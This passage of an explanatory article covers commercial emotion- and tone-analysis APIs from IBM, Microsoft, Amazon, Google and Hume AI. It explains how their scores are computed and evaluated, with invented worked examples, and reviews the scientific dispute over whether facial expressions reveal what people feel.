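# Commercial emotion-analysis APIs and cloud tone analysers: what they measure, how they are validated and where they fail

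## What are emotion-analysis services, and which ones are on sale?

An emotion-analysis service is a paid cloud product that takes a text, a voice recording or a picture of a face and returns scores for emotion, sentiment or tone. The customer's software sends the material through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies between programs, and receives a list of labels with values, such as "frustration 0.68". Call centres use these scores to find angry callers, and market researchers use them to compare reactions to an advertisement. Hume AI's product page, *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use*, also lists job interviews as a use.

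The products on sale keep changing. Microsoft began withdrawing emotion scores for faces in 2022, IBM shut down its best-known text product in 2023, and Hume AI closed one service in June 2026 and launched another in October. In late 2026, buyers can still get emotion scores for text from IBM, for faces from Amazon and Google, and for voices and faces from Hume. General-purpose AI models now do the same job, and anyone can ask one whether a caller sounds upset.

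### What the scores describe

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is, without naming an emotion. Tone is how a message comes across, which may include emotions but also manners such as confident or tentative. Suppose a customer writes to a shop: "I would be grateful if someone could finally tell me where my parcel is." The sentiment is negative, most readers would call the emotion frustration, and the tone is polite. A service that scores only sentiment cannot distinguish this customer from one who is sad about a broken gift, and a service that detects politeness might group the message with thank-you notes.

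Vendors describe emotion in two ways. Most use named categories. The classic list, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, has six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* blames that list for a generation of products that sort faces and voices into a few categories, and argues that listeners can reliably tell dozens of states apart. Hume sells longer lists, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. Longer lists also require raters to agree on finer distinctions and leave fewer examples for each label.

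The other way is to place each expression on two scales instead of naming an emotion: valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Sadness is unpleasant and calm, while joy is pleasant and usually excited. This avoids arguments over which emotions belong on the list, but it puts anger and fear close together, since both are unpleasant and excited. Hume AI calls this approach even more reductive than the six categories.

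### How to read a test result

Testing a service requires reference labels, which are the answers the test counts as correct. Microsoft researchers, describing their own work on emotion in speech, write that labels typically come from crowdsourcing, in which many paid strangers listen and choose a label. Experts can also supply labels. Intel's *Do They See What We See?* describes 2,500 computer-generated faces that psychologists rated from 0 to 7 on each of 40 emotions. Other collections use actors, and the label is the emotion the actor was told to perform. Raters supply perceived emotion, which is what observers see, hear or read in a person, and actors supply expressed emotion, which is what a person displays, on purpose or not. Both differ from felt emotion, which is what the person experiences.

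An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A customer sends ten recorded calls to a service that returns an anger score from 0 to 1, and the customer treats any score of 0.5 or more as a report of anger.

| Call | Reference label | Anger score | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | angry | 0.95 | angry |
| B | angry | 0.90 | angry |
| C | not angry | 0.80 | angry |
| D | angry | 0.70 | angry |
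| E | not angry | 0.60 | angry |
| F | not angry | 0.40 | not angry |
| G | angry | 0.30 | not angry |
| H | not angry | 0.20 | not angry |
| I | not angry | 0.10 | not angry |
| J | not angry | 0.05 | not angry |

Accuracy is the share of reports that match the reference label, here seven out of ten. That figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would reach. Flipping a coin would give about 50% here, and a program that always answered "not angry" would get 60%. With eight equally common emotions, random guessing gets 12.5%, so 50% would be a respectable result.

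Recall is the share of true cases that the service finds, which here is three of the four angry calls, or 75%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, which is three of five, or 60%. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the emotion is in the material. In the example, the service wrongly flags a third of the calm calls. If a call centre has 40 angry calls in every 1,000 and the service has the same error rates, it will find 30 of them and also flag 320 calm ones, so precision drops from 60% to about 9%.

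AUC ("area under the curve") does not use the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The four angry calls and six others make 24 pairs, and the angry call scores higher in 20 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Some vendors multiply by 100 and would report 83. AUC measures only the order of the scores. If the vendor halved every score in the table, the AUC would still be 0.83, but no call would reach the 0.5 cut-off and recall would fall to zero.

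A service is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the calls it scores around 0.8 for anger should be angry. The five highest scores in the table average 0.79, but only three of those calls are angry, so the service's high scores seem too high. The five lowest average 0.21, and one of those calls is angry, which is about right. A real check needs hundreds of calls, but a customer who wants to act on "anger above 0.75" needs to know the calibration as well as the AUC.

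All of these figures apply only to the material tested. Domain shift is a difference between the material a model was built or tested on and the material it is used on. In an October 2026 post carried in Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), Hume describes the emotion-labelled part of its speech training data as more than 210,000 recordings of mostly performed speech. A call from a tired customer on a bad phone line differs from this material, and only a test on such calls can show whether the scores are accurate for them.

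### Text

IBM Watson Tone Analyzer made "tone" a category of software. InfoQ's *IBM Expands Watson Cognitive APIs* described it in March 2016, along with a related product, Emotion Analysis, which scored text for joy, fear, sadness, disgust and anger. IBM demonstrated Emotion Analysis on a fifteen-word fragment about the day the writer won a place to study economics. It scored the text 0.93 for joy and less than 0.1 for each of the other four emotions, which seems reasonable.

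Tone Analyzer also scored three language tones (analytical, confident and tentative) and five social tones (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional range). The social tones are the "Big Five" personality traits used by psychologists, with emotional range also known as neuroticism. The same fifteen-word fragment scored 0.74 for agreeableness and 0.78 for emotional range. Inferring personality from fifteen words is a much bolder claim than detecting joy in them, but IBM returned both kinds of score in the same format. The catalogue entry *Tone Analyzer* (2022) still listed all thirteen tones in February 2022.

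The label "confident" was easy to misread because it described the writer's manner, not how certain the classification was. UiPath's *Analyze General Tone*, a guide for customers who used Tone Analyzer through UiPath's automation software, gives the example that "I am positive he is guilty" would count as confident, while "I think he did it" might count as tentative.

Desmarais's *Introducing The IBM Watson Tone Analyzer Add-On*, written for IBM, suggests a typical use of the service, which is to pass any customer message with an anger score above 0.75 to a human agent. A rule like that makes a business process depend on one vendor's scores. IBM closed Tone Analyzer to new customers on February 24, 2022 and ended it a year later, according to the notice quoted in the programmers' forum thread *No module named 'ibm_watson.natural_language_understanding_v3'*. BMC, a software company that had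 built the service into its own platform, gives the same end date in *Deprecated features*. It had stopped enabling the service for new customers in April 2022 and was still looking for a replacement.

IBM's closest alternative was Natural Language Understanding, a broader text service with features for sentiment, emotion and tone, but it was not a direct replacement. In *Reconciling results within Tone Analyzer*, Toczala (2021), an IBM employee, told a customer that the two services used different tone models with different training, and that neither was wrong. He usually advised trying both to see which fitted. IBM's *Tone classification* describes a tone model in the company's Watson language library with the labels excited, frustrated, impolite, polite, sad, satisfied and sympathetic. Anger is not among them, so a customer moving to that model would have had to rebuild the 0.75 rule around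 "frustrated" and test it again.

IBM's Natural Language Understanding is still available. In September 2026 its technical reference, *Natural Language Understanding*, described a working service that accepts plain text, raw HTML or a public web address, and IBM's documentation still listed a guide to analysing tone.

Google's and Amazon's main text products are narrower and focus on sentiment. Google's Natural Language API returns a score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and a second number for the amount of feeling in the whole text. Amazon Comprehend classifies a text as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, with a confidence score for each. Neither product labels specific emotions such as anger.

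It is unclear whether Google will keep offering its sentiment call. In *Analyze sentiment deprecation?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer, maraujo1, asked whether it would continue. Someone replied that their "understanding" was that Google had replaced the API with a version inside Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform, and that the sentiment call was still available there. Anyone planning to depend on it would need to confirm this with Google.

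### Faces

Azure Face is Microsoft's cloud service for analysing pictures of faces. On June 21, 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature meant to infer emotional states. The feature closed to new customers that day, and existing customers could use it until June 30, 2023. Microsoft also retired the estimates of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. It kept the functions that locate a face and measure things like head angle and blur.

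Microsoft said its work with internal and outside researchers had raised questions about privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and whether the link between facial expression and emotional state holds across uses, regions and populations. It also said that open access to predictions of emotional state made misuse easy, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Fortune noted that critics had been making these points for years. Companies had already used such technology to monitor job applicants during interviews.

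Microsoft published no error rates with the decision, so we can't tell from the announcement how often Azure Face was wrong. The objection about generalising would apply even if the measured error rate were low. If the link between facial expressions and feelings varies from place to place, a model can match its reference labels well and still mislead customers. Microsoft kept the capability for controlled accessibility uses such as Seeing AI, an app for people with visual impairments.

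Amazon and Google continued to sell emotion analysis. *Emotion*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists eight emotions that Amazon Rekognition returns: happy, sad, angry, confused, disgusted, surprised, calm and fear, plus "unknown". All but confused and calm are among Ekman's six basic emotions. Rekognition gives each emotion a confidence score from 0 to 100. AWS warns customers not to treat the result as a person's internal emotional state, and forbids uses that would break the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

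Google's Vision API covers fewer emotions (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) and rates each in words instead of numbers. In the sample response in Google Cloud's *Detecting faces*, joy is "very likely" while sorrow and anger are "very unlikely". Deno's *FaceAnnotation* lists the full scale, which has five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely", plus "unknown". A customer can still rank faces by these words, with many ties, but cannot check calibration until Google states how often a "likely" rating should be correct. Code samples in the Chinese edition of the guide, Google Cloud's *偵測圖片中的臉孔和臉部特徵*, still printed all four emotions in August 2026.

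### Voice

Hume AI has gone further than other vendors in analysing the voice. Its earlier Expression Measurement API had separate models for the tune and rhythm of speech, sounds such as laughs and sighs, the wording of a text, and faces (Hume AI, *Hume API*). Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ* later announced that the service was ending, with May 14, 2026 as the last day to start new jobs in the company's web playground and June 14 as the last day to use the API or download results.

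Less than four months later, on October 6, Hume AI announced its "Expression APIs", and by November its documentation described a new product under the old name. In the old service, a higher score meant a more intense expression, and scores could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* explained in mid-November that every score in the new service is a probability from 0 to 1, so a cut-off chosen for the old scores has no known meaning for the new ones. The new documentation has endpoints (the addresses a program sends requests to) for audio and for images or video, but none for text, although the product page advertises text too.

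Hume AI's list of labels is long and still changing. For speech, the company announced 414 expression labels in October, documented 415 on November 18 and listed 413 by December 1, along with 190 vocal qualities such as "monotone". For faces, it lists 48 expressions and 27 visible descriptions such as "smile". Hume AI warns developers that it may add labels without changing the version number, but the fall from 415 to 413 means that labels can also be removed. Access is by arrangement with the company.

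In November Hume also opened a waiting list for its Audio Decision API, which has no fixed labels. The user writes a question, such as "Does the customer sound frustrated?", and a set of possible answers, and the service returns a probability for each answer.

### General models doing the same work

General AI models can also analyse emotion when someone asks them to in plain words. A language model can rate the anger in an email, and models that accept sound or pictures can do the same for a call or a face. The customer needs no specialist vendor and can change the labels by rewriting the request.

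The clearest sign that general models now compete with specialist services comes from Hume's own tests. In the October results that Releasebot reposted, Hume compared 11 systems on more than 9,000 recordings from 32 public collections. Its speech model had the highest overall AUC, ahead of Google's general model Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the two performed comparably on Hume's internal ratings of finer-grained emotions in 16 languages. Since Hume has an incentive to show a gap, a near tie on its own data is good evidence that a general model can do this job.

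Most general models give a single answer instead of a set of probabilities, so customers can't rank results by score or check calibration. Google's Gemini Decision 1, which Hume included in a November comparison, is an exception and returns a probability for each answer. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* also reports that when Hume used general speech models to rate voices automatically, they sometimes seemed to infer the emotion from the text instead of the sound. A model that does this would misjudge a caller who says "that's fine" through gritted teeth.

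## How does a service turn a text, a voice or a face into a score?

Most services follow the same steps. Software cuts the material into pieces, converts each piece into numbers, and feeds the numbers to a model that the vendor has trained on rated examples. The model gives each piece a score for every label, and the service may then combine these scores into one result for the whole email, call or video. The vendor makes choices at every step, and a customer who receives only a score such as "frustration 0.68" can't see most of them.

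### Text

Early text services relied on word lists. IBM's *Emotion Detection library* describes a system with dictionaries for anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness. Rules mark each word that appears in a dictionary, and a scoring model turns the marked words into emotion scores for each sentence and for the whole document. Anyone can check which words raised the anger score, but the method is poor at detecting when one word changes the meaning of another. In a test for Popular Science's *IBM Thinks It Can Make You a Better Writer*, an early version of Tone Analyzer gave "I'm angry" and "not angry" the same anger score because it processed one word at a time.

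Newer services use neural networks that take context into account. Software splits the text into sentences and then into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so "angry" after "not" gets different numbers from "angry" after "I'm". The network then computes a score for each label. According to Hume AI, its earlier text model used up to 50 preceding tokens even when the customer wanted a separate score for every word.

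Vendors differ in how much text they score at once. Google scores each sentence and the whole document. The model in IBM's *Emotion classification* scores only the whole text and works best on texts of up to 1,000 characters, so IBM advises splitting anything longer. The customer then has to decide how to combine the scores. Tone Analyzer scored both the document and its sentences, and in 2021 a customer asked on IBM's forum how the document tones were calculated from the sentence tones. Toczala, replying for IBM, did not give the calculation.

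Microsoft is more open about its sentiment service, which labels a document negative if at least one sentence is negative and the rest are neutral, positive if at least one is positive and the rest are neutral, and "mixed" if there is at least one of each. Under this rule, a single complaint among 19 neutral sentences makes an email negative, and adding "Thanks, you've been great!" at the end makes it mixed.

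A document's overall scores can also hide a sentence that scores strongly. In sample output from Microsoft, the sentence "The food and service were unacceptable" scores 0.99 for negative, but the review containing it is labelled "mixed", with 0.52 for negative and 0.47 for positive. A restaurant that sorted its reviews by the document's negative score would find this one somewhere in the middle.

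### Faces

Before scoring a face, a service runs a detector that draws a box around each likely face and estimates the probability that the box contains one. By default, Hume AI's earlier service, described in *Facial expression*, dropped any box with a probability below 0.99 or a size under 60 pixels. It processed three frames per second of video, so an expression lasting a fifth of a second could fall between two frames.

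Face detectors make mistakes that carry through to the results. Hume AI warned that its software sometimes found faces in shadows or reflections, or counted the same person twice after the lighting changed. Hume AI says the new service scores only the two largest faces in an image unless the customer changes the setting. In a recording of a six-person meeting, that default would leave out most of the participants.

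The software then crops the picture to the box. It usually also aligns the face, rotating and resizing it so that the eyes and mouth are in roughly the same place every time. A neural network converts the pixels into numbers and scores the labels.

Hume AI's earlier service could return three kinds of score for one face: the strength of individual muscle movements from the Facial Action Coding System, a standard catalogue; plain descriptions such as "smile"; and emotions. In the company's sample output, a face scores 0.82 for pulling up the corners of the lips, 0.91 for "smile" and 0.482 for joy. Anyone can check the first two against the picture, but the joy score depends on how raters interpreted similar faces.

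### Speech

A speech service first sets how much of the recording each score covers. Hume's earlier service offered a score for each word, sentence, utterance (a stretch of speech between pauses) or speaker's turn. Hume AI's *Speech prosody* also describes a sliding window, which ignores pauses and moves along the recording in fixed steps. Its sample request uses four-second windows that start one second apart.

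Next, software describes the sound in numbers. The older method calculates acoustic features that engineers have chosen, such as pitch, loudness and speaking rate. The newer method runs the sound through a neural network trained on a large amount of speech. The network produces an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar clips. Engineers can interpret acoustic features directly, but usually not the individual numbers in an embedding. A final part of the model turns the features or the embedding into scores.

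Some services also transcribe the recording. Hume's earlier voice model did not score the words, but it still depended on transcription. According to Hume AI, if the transcription software could not identify the language, or the recording was too poor, the customer got an error message and no voice scores. A call centre that averaged the scores it received would have left out callers with bad phone lines.

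### How rated examples train the model

A model's scores depend on the examples used to train it. Hume AI says it trained on more than 260,000 speech recordings and 370,000 facial images, from a collection with over a million human ratings. At the start of training, a model's scores are close to arbitrary. A program measures how far they are from the human ratings and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, often many times.

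A common error formula for a single label is:

error = −[ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

Here y is the rating, p is the model's score and ln is the natural logarithm. If the raters all heard anger, y is 1. A score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.51 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.11, so training pushes the score up. If seven raters in ten heard anger and the vendor sets y to 0.7, the error is lowest when the model's score is also 0.7, so the model learns to predict the raters' judgements, including their disagreements.

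Before training, many developers turn the ratings into yes-or-no labels, which requires a cut-off. Palotti (2023), in *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion*, discusses a collection in which raters score the strength of an emotion from 0 to 3, and finds that the choice of cut-off matters considerably. If three raters give a clip 0, 1 and 2 for anger, the average is 1, so the clip is labelled as anger with a cut-off of 0.5 but not with a cut-off of 1.5. Two vendors that train on the same recordings with different cut-offs could therefore sell services that disagree about mildly irritated customers.

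### Softmax and sigmoid

A model's last step usually starts from one raw score per label, which can be any positive or negative number. Two formulas are common for turning raw scores into values between 0 and 1. With z for a label's raw score and e for the constant 2.718, they are:

softmax score of a label = e^z ÷ (the sum of e^z over all labels)

sigmoid score of a label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Softmax divides each label's value by the total, so the scores always sum to 1 and the labels compete. Sigmoid uses only the label's own raw score, so several labels can be high together, or none. Here are both formulas applied to the same invented email:

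| Label | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sadness | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Joy | −2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 1.73 |

If the writer adds a sad sentence that raises the raw score for sadness to 2 without changing the one for anger, the softmax score for anger drops from 0.72 to just under 0.50, while the sigmoid score for anger stays at 0.88. With softmax, a message can therefore fall below an anger cut-off without expressing any less anger.

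The formulas also give different results for unemotional text. A delivery notice might get a raw score of −3 for all three labels. Softmax would give each label 0.33, because the scores have to sum to 1, while sigmoid would give each 0.05. A softmax service therefore needs a "neutral" label.

A customer can often rule out softmax by adding up the scores. InfoQ lists these scores for IBM's 2016 fragment about winning a place to study economics: anger 0.045, disgust 0.023, joy 0.93, fear 0.035 and sadness 0.07. They sum to 1.103, so they can't be shares of one whole, and 0.93 does not mean that the text is 93% joy. The scores are consistent with a sigmoid or another method that scores each label separately.

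The newer IBM model behaves similarly. For "I'm so annoyed that this code won't run", IBM shows anger at 0.615 and sadness at 0.197, with all five emotions totalling 0.923. A pie chart would distort both examples because charting software rescales the slices to 100%. Joy in the first text would fall to 84%, and anger in the second would rise to 67%.

Microsoft says its positive, negative and neutral scores add up to 1, as softmax scores would. Veritone, an AI software company, tells developers that the positive and negative values in its format are independent. A review that praises the food and condemns the service could therefore score 0.8 on both in Veritone's format, but not in Microsoft's, where the two scores can't total more than 1.

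### Google's score and magnitude

Google's sentiment service returns a score from −1 to 1 and a magnitude, which starts at 0, has no upper limit, and counts positive and negative emotion alike. Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics* uses the Gettysburg Address as an example. The speech's first sentence scores 0.8, but the whole speech scores 0.2, with a magnitude of 3.6.

Google does not give the exact calculation, but another of its examples suggests one. A short text about music mentions the singer Marvin Gaye twice, once as "the best" (0.4) and once in a sentence about how sad his death was (−0.2). Google gives him a combined score of 0.1, which is the average of the two, and a magnitude of 0.6, which is their sum without the minus sign. The writer admires Gaye in both sentences, but the sad one lowers the score.

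If a document's score combines the scores of its sentences, strong positive and negative feelings can cancel out. Suppose a customer writes, "The driver was wonderful. The table arrived in pieces." If the sentences score 0.8 and −0.8, the document has a score of 0 and a magnitude of 1.6. "The table arrived on Tuesday. It is brown." would also score about 0, but its magnitude would be near 0. Google Cloud therefore recommends using magnitude to tell mixed texts from neutral ones.

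That works best for texts of similar length, because each added sentence can raise the magnitude. Sixteen bland sentences that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 would also produce a score of 0 and a magnitude of 1.6. Dividing the magnitude by the number of sentences distinguishes the two texts, giving 0.8 for the broken table and 0.1 for the bland text.

### What a manager sees

Managers usually see a model's scores through a dashboard, and its settings can change the results they see as much as the model does. Google's guide suggests that a customer might start by counting any score over 0.25 as clearly positive, and later lower the cut-off to 0.15. The Gettysburg Address, which scores 0.2, would then count as clearly positive. If 30 of a call centre's 100 calls scored above 0.25 and another 20 scored between the two cut-offs, the change would raise the positive share of the same calls from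 30% to 50%.

Some services withhold scores below a cut-off. IBM's 2016 version of Tone Analyzer returned every score, but the 2017 version returned only those of at least 0.5. If one message scores 0.9 for anger and nine others score 0.1, the average is 0.18. The 2017 version would return only the 0.9, so a dashboard that averages the scores it receives would show 0.9, and one that counts missing scores as zero would show 0.09. According to Hume AI's documentation, its new service also returns only the scores that pass a cut-off.

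Software between the vendor and the customer may discard more information. UiPath's *Marketplace User Guide* describes a connector to Tone Analyzer that passes on only the document's most prominent tone. A message that scored 0.80 for sadness and 0.78 for anger would arrive only as sad. Desmarais suggested sending messages with an anger score above 0.75 to a human agent, but a rule that relied on the connector's output would miss this one.

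The length of the window matters most for short outbursts. Suppose a caller speaks for 12 seconds and shouts for two of them, and a model would score the shouting 0.9 for anger and the rest 0.1. If the score for a longer stretch is the average, which real models only approximate, the whole turn scores 0.23. A four-second window that contains all the shouting scores 0.5, enough to trigger an alert set at 0.5.

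The position of the windows matters too. If consecutive four-second windows don't overlap and the shouting is split evenly between two of them, each scores 0.3 and neither triggers the alert. If the windows start one second apart, three of them contain the whole outburst, and a dashboard that counts angry windows counts it three times.

Averaging over a whole call hides the order of events. Amazon Connect, AWS's call-centre product, has an analysis feature called Contact Lens. CloudHesive's *Investigate Sentiment Scores with Contact Lens for Amazon Connect*, by a consultancy, explains that the feature scores each turn from −5 to 5, derives a score for each quarter of the call, and averages the quarters. Three invented calls show what the average leaves out:

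| Call | First quarter | Second | Third | Last quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the problem | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent upsets a happy caller | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Caller checks an address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging by quarter also gives more weight to each turn in a quarter with few turns. Suppose a caller's only turn in the first quarter scores −5, and nine later turns, three in each remaining quarter, score 1. The average over all ten turns is 0.4, but if each quarter's score is the average of its turns, the average over quarters is −0.5.

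Managers can recover some of this detail. AWS lets them search for calls in which the sentiment changed, which would distinguish the first two calls in the table. For chats, they can also separate the time a customer spends with an agent from the time spent with a bot or in a queue. This matters if managers use the scores to judge staff, because a customer may be furious about the wait before the agent replies. According to Google Cloud, its call-centre console shows a sentiment score next to each agent's name, so a manager can compare staff without opening any conversations.

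### Asking a general model for a label

Google gives an example prompt for its general model Gemini that requests a transcript with speakers and timestamps and includes the instruction "Identify the primary emotion: Happy, Sad, Angry, or Neutral." The request also includes a schema, which specifies the form of the answer and restricts the emotion field to those four words.

The result is a list of segments, each with a speaker, a time, the words and one emotion. Like most general models, this one gives no score, so a manager cannot adjust a cut-off. The schema requires an emotion for every segment and has no "unclear" option, so even a mumbled segment gets one of the four labels. If a caller is both angry and sad in a segment, only one of those emotions is recorded. The prompt also doesn't specify a segment length, so the model sets where each segment starts and ends. The number of angry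 segments therefore depends partly on how the model divided the call.

Like other language models, Gemini writes one token at a time, using a softmax to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Google's example returns only the chosen word, so the customer can't tell a narrow choice between "sad" and "angry" from a clear one. The customer could ask for an anger score from 0 to 1 instead, but the model would write that number the same way it writes any other text. The customer would have to compare the scores with labelled calls to find out whether calls scored 0.8 are angry more often than calls scored 0.6.

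Customers can also combine the two kinds of product. Hume AI suggested turning its scores into a sentence such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated" and adding it to a language model's prompt. Someone has to decide what score counts as "a little", and the language model doesn't receive the original number.

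## Do the scores show what a person feels?

An employee is on a video call when her manager cancels her holiday. She is furious, but she smiles and says "No problem" in a bright voice. A service that analyses the recording will probably give her a high score for joy. Whether that score is correct depends on which emotion it is supposed to measure. Her felt emotion is anger, her expressed emotion is cheerfulness, and her perceived emotion is probably happiness, at least for strangers who see only the clip.

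Reference labels from raters or actors would miss the employee's anger, because raters would go by her smile and only she could report what she felt. A service that scored her 0.9 for joy would pass the test and still mislead a manager who concluded that she didn't mind. Likewise, if she wrote "Happy to move it!", raters who read only that message would have no reason to label it as anger.

The emotion observers perceive also depends on what they know. A colleague who had heard about the holiday for months might think the smile was forced. Raters usually lack that background, so their labels describe how the clip looks to a stranger.

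### What vendors say the scores mean

In its warning about internal emotional states, AWS gives the example of a person who puts on a sad face without being sad. The employee is the reverse case. If Rekognition returned "happy" with a confidence of 97, the number would be the model's confidence that her face looks happy. The result does not include the warning, so a manager who sees "happy 97" on a dashboard may never have read it.

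Hume AI's documentation for its earlier service described each score as the likelihood that an average perceiver would apply a given label to the expression. It stated that the scores were "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing", and that scores for the face and the voice could differ considerably at the same moment. Hume AI's *About the Science* gave a similar warning for the company's face and voice models, and described its text model as covering emotions that people often perceive from language.

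Brooks (2024) describes the employee's situation in *Can AI "detect" emotions?*, a post on Hume's website, noting that people "also smile while angry and laugh while sad". According to Brooks, a high joy score predicts that a plurality of people would read the expression as joyful if they saw it out of context. By that standard, a high joy score for the employee is correct. Hume gave its raters no definitions of the emotion words, so "joy" means whatever they took it to mean.

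### Inferring anger from a scowl

Vendors have not always been this careful. Microsoft described the emotions listed for a service it later withdrew as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) quotes this description and reviews the evidence for the belief behind it, concentrating on Ekman's six emotions.

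Going from "she is smiling" to "she is happy" is what the review calls a reverse inference. It depends on the precision of smiles as a sign of happiness, but many experiments measure only their recall, which is how often happy people smile. The review sets four conditions for a reverse inference:

- **Reliability:** people usually make the expected face when they feel the emotion.
- **Specificity:** they rarely make that face at other times.
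- **Generalisability:** both findings hold outside the laboratory and in different populations.
- **Validity:** there are good grounds for treating the face as evidence of an inner state at all. Studies almost never test this.

The evidence that people reliably show emotions through the predicted facial expressions is weak. The review cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the predicted expression in 19% of emotional events on average. The figures for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. Barrett said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. At that rate, even software that detected every scowl would miss about three-quarters of cases of anger.

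Researchers know less about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion. Suppose a company's staff are angry in 100 of 1,000 moments on video calls, and scowl in 25 of those. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps because they are concentrating, that adds 45 scowls, and only 25 of the 70 (36%) indicate anger. If they scowl in just 1% of the other moments, the share rises to 25 of 34 (74%). A customer who doesn't know how often people scowl when they aren't angry can't tell how likely a scowl is to indicate anger.

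Smiles raise the same problem. The review describes two studies that looked for Duchenne smiles in judo fighters who had just won their matches. These smiles raise the cheeks and wrinkle the corners of the eyes, and are reputed to show real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in the first study, all of them during a social interaction, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. The employee on the video call is also interacting with someone, so their smile may reflect that more than how happy they are.

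Posed expressions make the link between expression and feeling look stronger than it is. When researchers ask people to show how they express an emotion, the poses match the predicted faces more closely than spontaneous reactions do. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* reports Barrett's explanation that people given a short prompt about a sad event fall back on stereotypes, such as a frown. A service could therefore do well in a test on posed faces and still miss most anger in real meetings.

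Even scientists can find it hard to establish what someone feels. In one experiment in the review, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and treated the scowls that followed as expressions of anger. They had no independent evidence that the babies were angry. Years later, members of the same research programme concluded that such movements indicated distress more generally.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on context, and that it is premature to use technology to draw conclusions about feelings from faces alone. This objection would apply even if a service measured every muscle movement perfectly.

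### Two readings of the same figures

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later found similar results in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, which combined studies of how often the six emotions occur together with their predicted faces. Average co-occurrence was 0.13 for complete expressions only and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the face averaged 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

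Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and argued that it would have been larger if the analysis had included some of the studies it left out.

Both sides have a point, because they are using different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected, but it is a poor basis for judging one employee. If felt anger and angry-looking faces both followed bell curves with that correlation, a person whose face looked angrier than average would be angrier than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

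### Cowen and Keltner's reply

The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that this research tests too narrow a theory. Cowen later founded Hume AI, and his essay *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* lists him as the company's chief scientist. He therefore has a commercial interest in the question, although that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

*Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019), a doctoral thesis that Keltner supervised, lists several reasons why an experiment might not find the expected facial expression. People can express an emotion through the voice and posture as well as the face, and they can feel a blend of emotions. The same event can also produce different feelings in different people. One employee might be angry about a cancelled holiday and another relieved, so a missing scowl may mean that the person wasn't angry.

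Cowen also objects to tests that allow only one word per expression. Suppose one observer sees 55% anger and 45% sadness in a face, and another sees 45% anger and 55% sadness. They almost agree, but a one-word test records "anger" for the first and "sadness" for the second, and counts this as a disagreement. Graded scores would show how similar their judgements are.

*Mapping the Passions* (2019), an article by Cowen, Keltner and two colleagues, concludes that tests of the six-emotion model do not test what faces can reveal in general. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a missing scowl as proof that a face contains no information, but it doesn't show that the employee's smile contains any trace of her anger. The article leaves the question of how much faces reveal to future work, which would use machine learning to analyse faces together with other behaviour and context.

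Much of the evidence for a richer set of expressions concerns how people perceive them. Cowen's thesis reports that people recognise 24 kinds of emotion in 2,032 short vocal sounds, and 28 in 1,500 expressions of the face and body. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, a later study by researchers including Brooks and Keltner, found that the meanings people give to faces blend gradually into one another. These results support graded scores and longer lists of labels for perceived emotion. Researchers can obtain such results without knowing what anyone in the recordings felt.

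The number of emotion categories is also in dispute. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Barrett and colleagues have suggested that a statistical method Cowen and Keltner used favours the categories that the researchers chose in advance.

Context could help a model, but it would also change what the score is based on. A general AI model that read the transcript of the video call might infer that people get angry when they lose a holiday. It would then be right about this employee and wrong about the relieved one, even if both smiled in the same way.

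### Testing faces against reported feelings

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) tested how well scores for the emotions perceived in people's faces predict what those people say they felt. Participants watched short videos in front of a webcam, chose from 34 emotions and rated how strongly they had felt each one. The study collected 45,231 recorded reactions to 2,185 videos. Human raters and a neural network then scored the faces for perceived emotions, and a statistical model used those scores to predict the feelings participants had reported.

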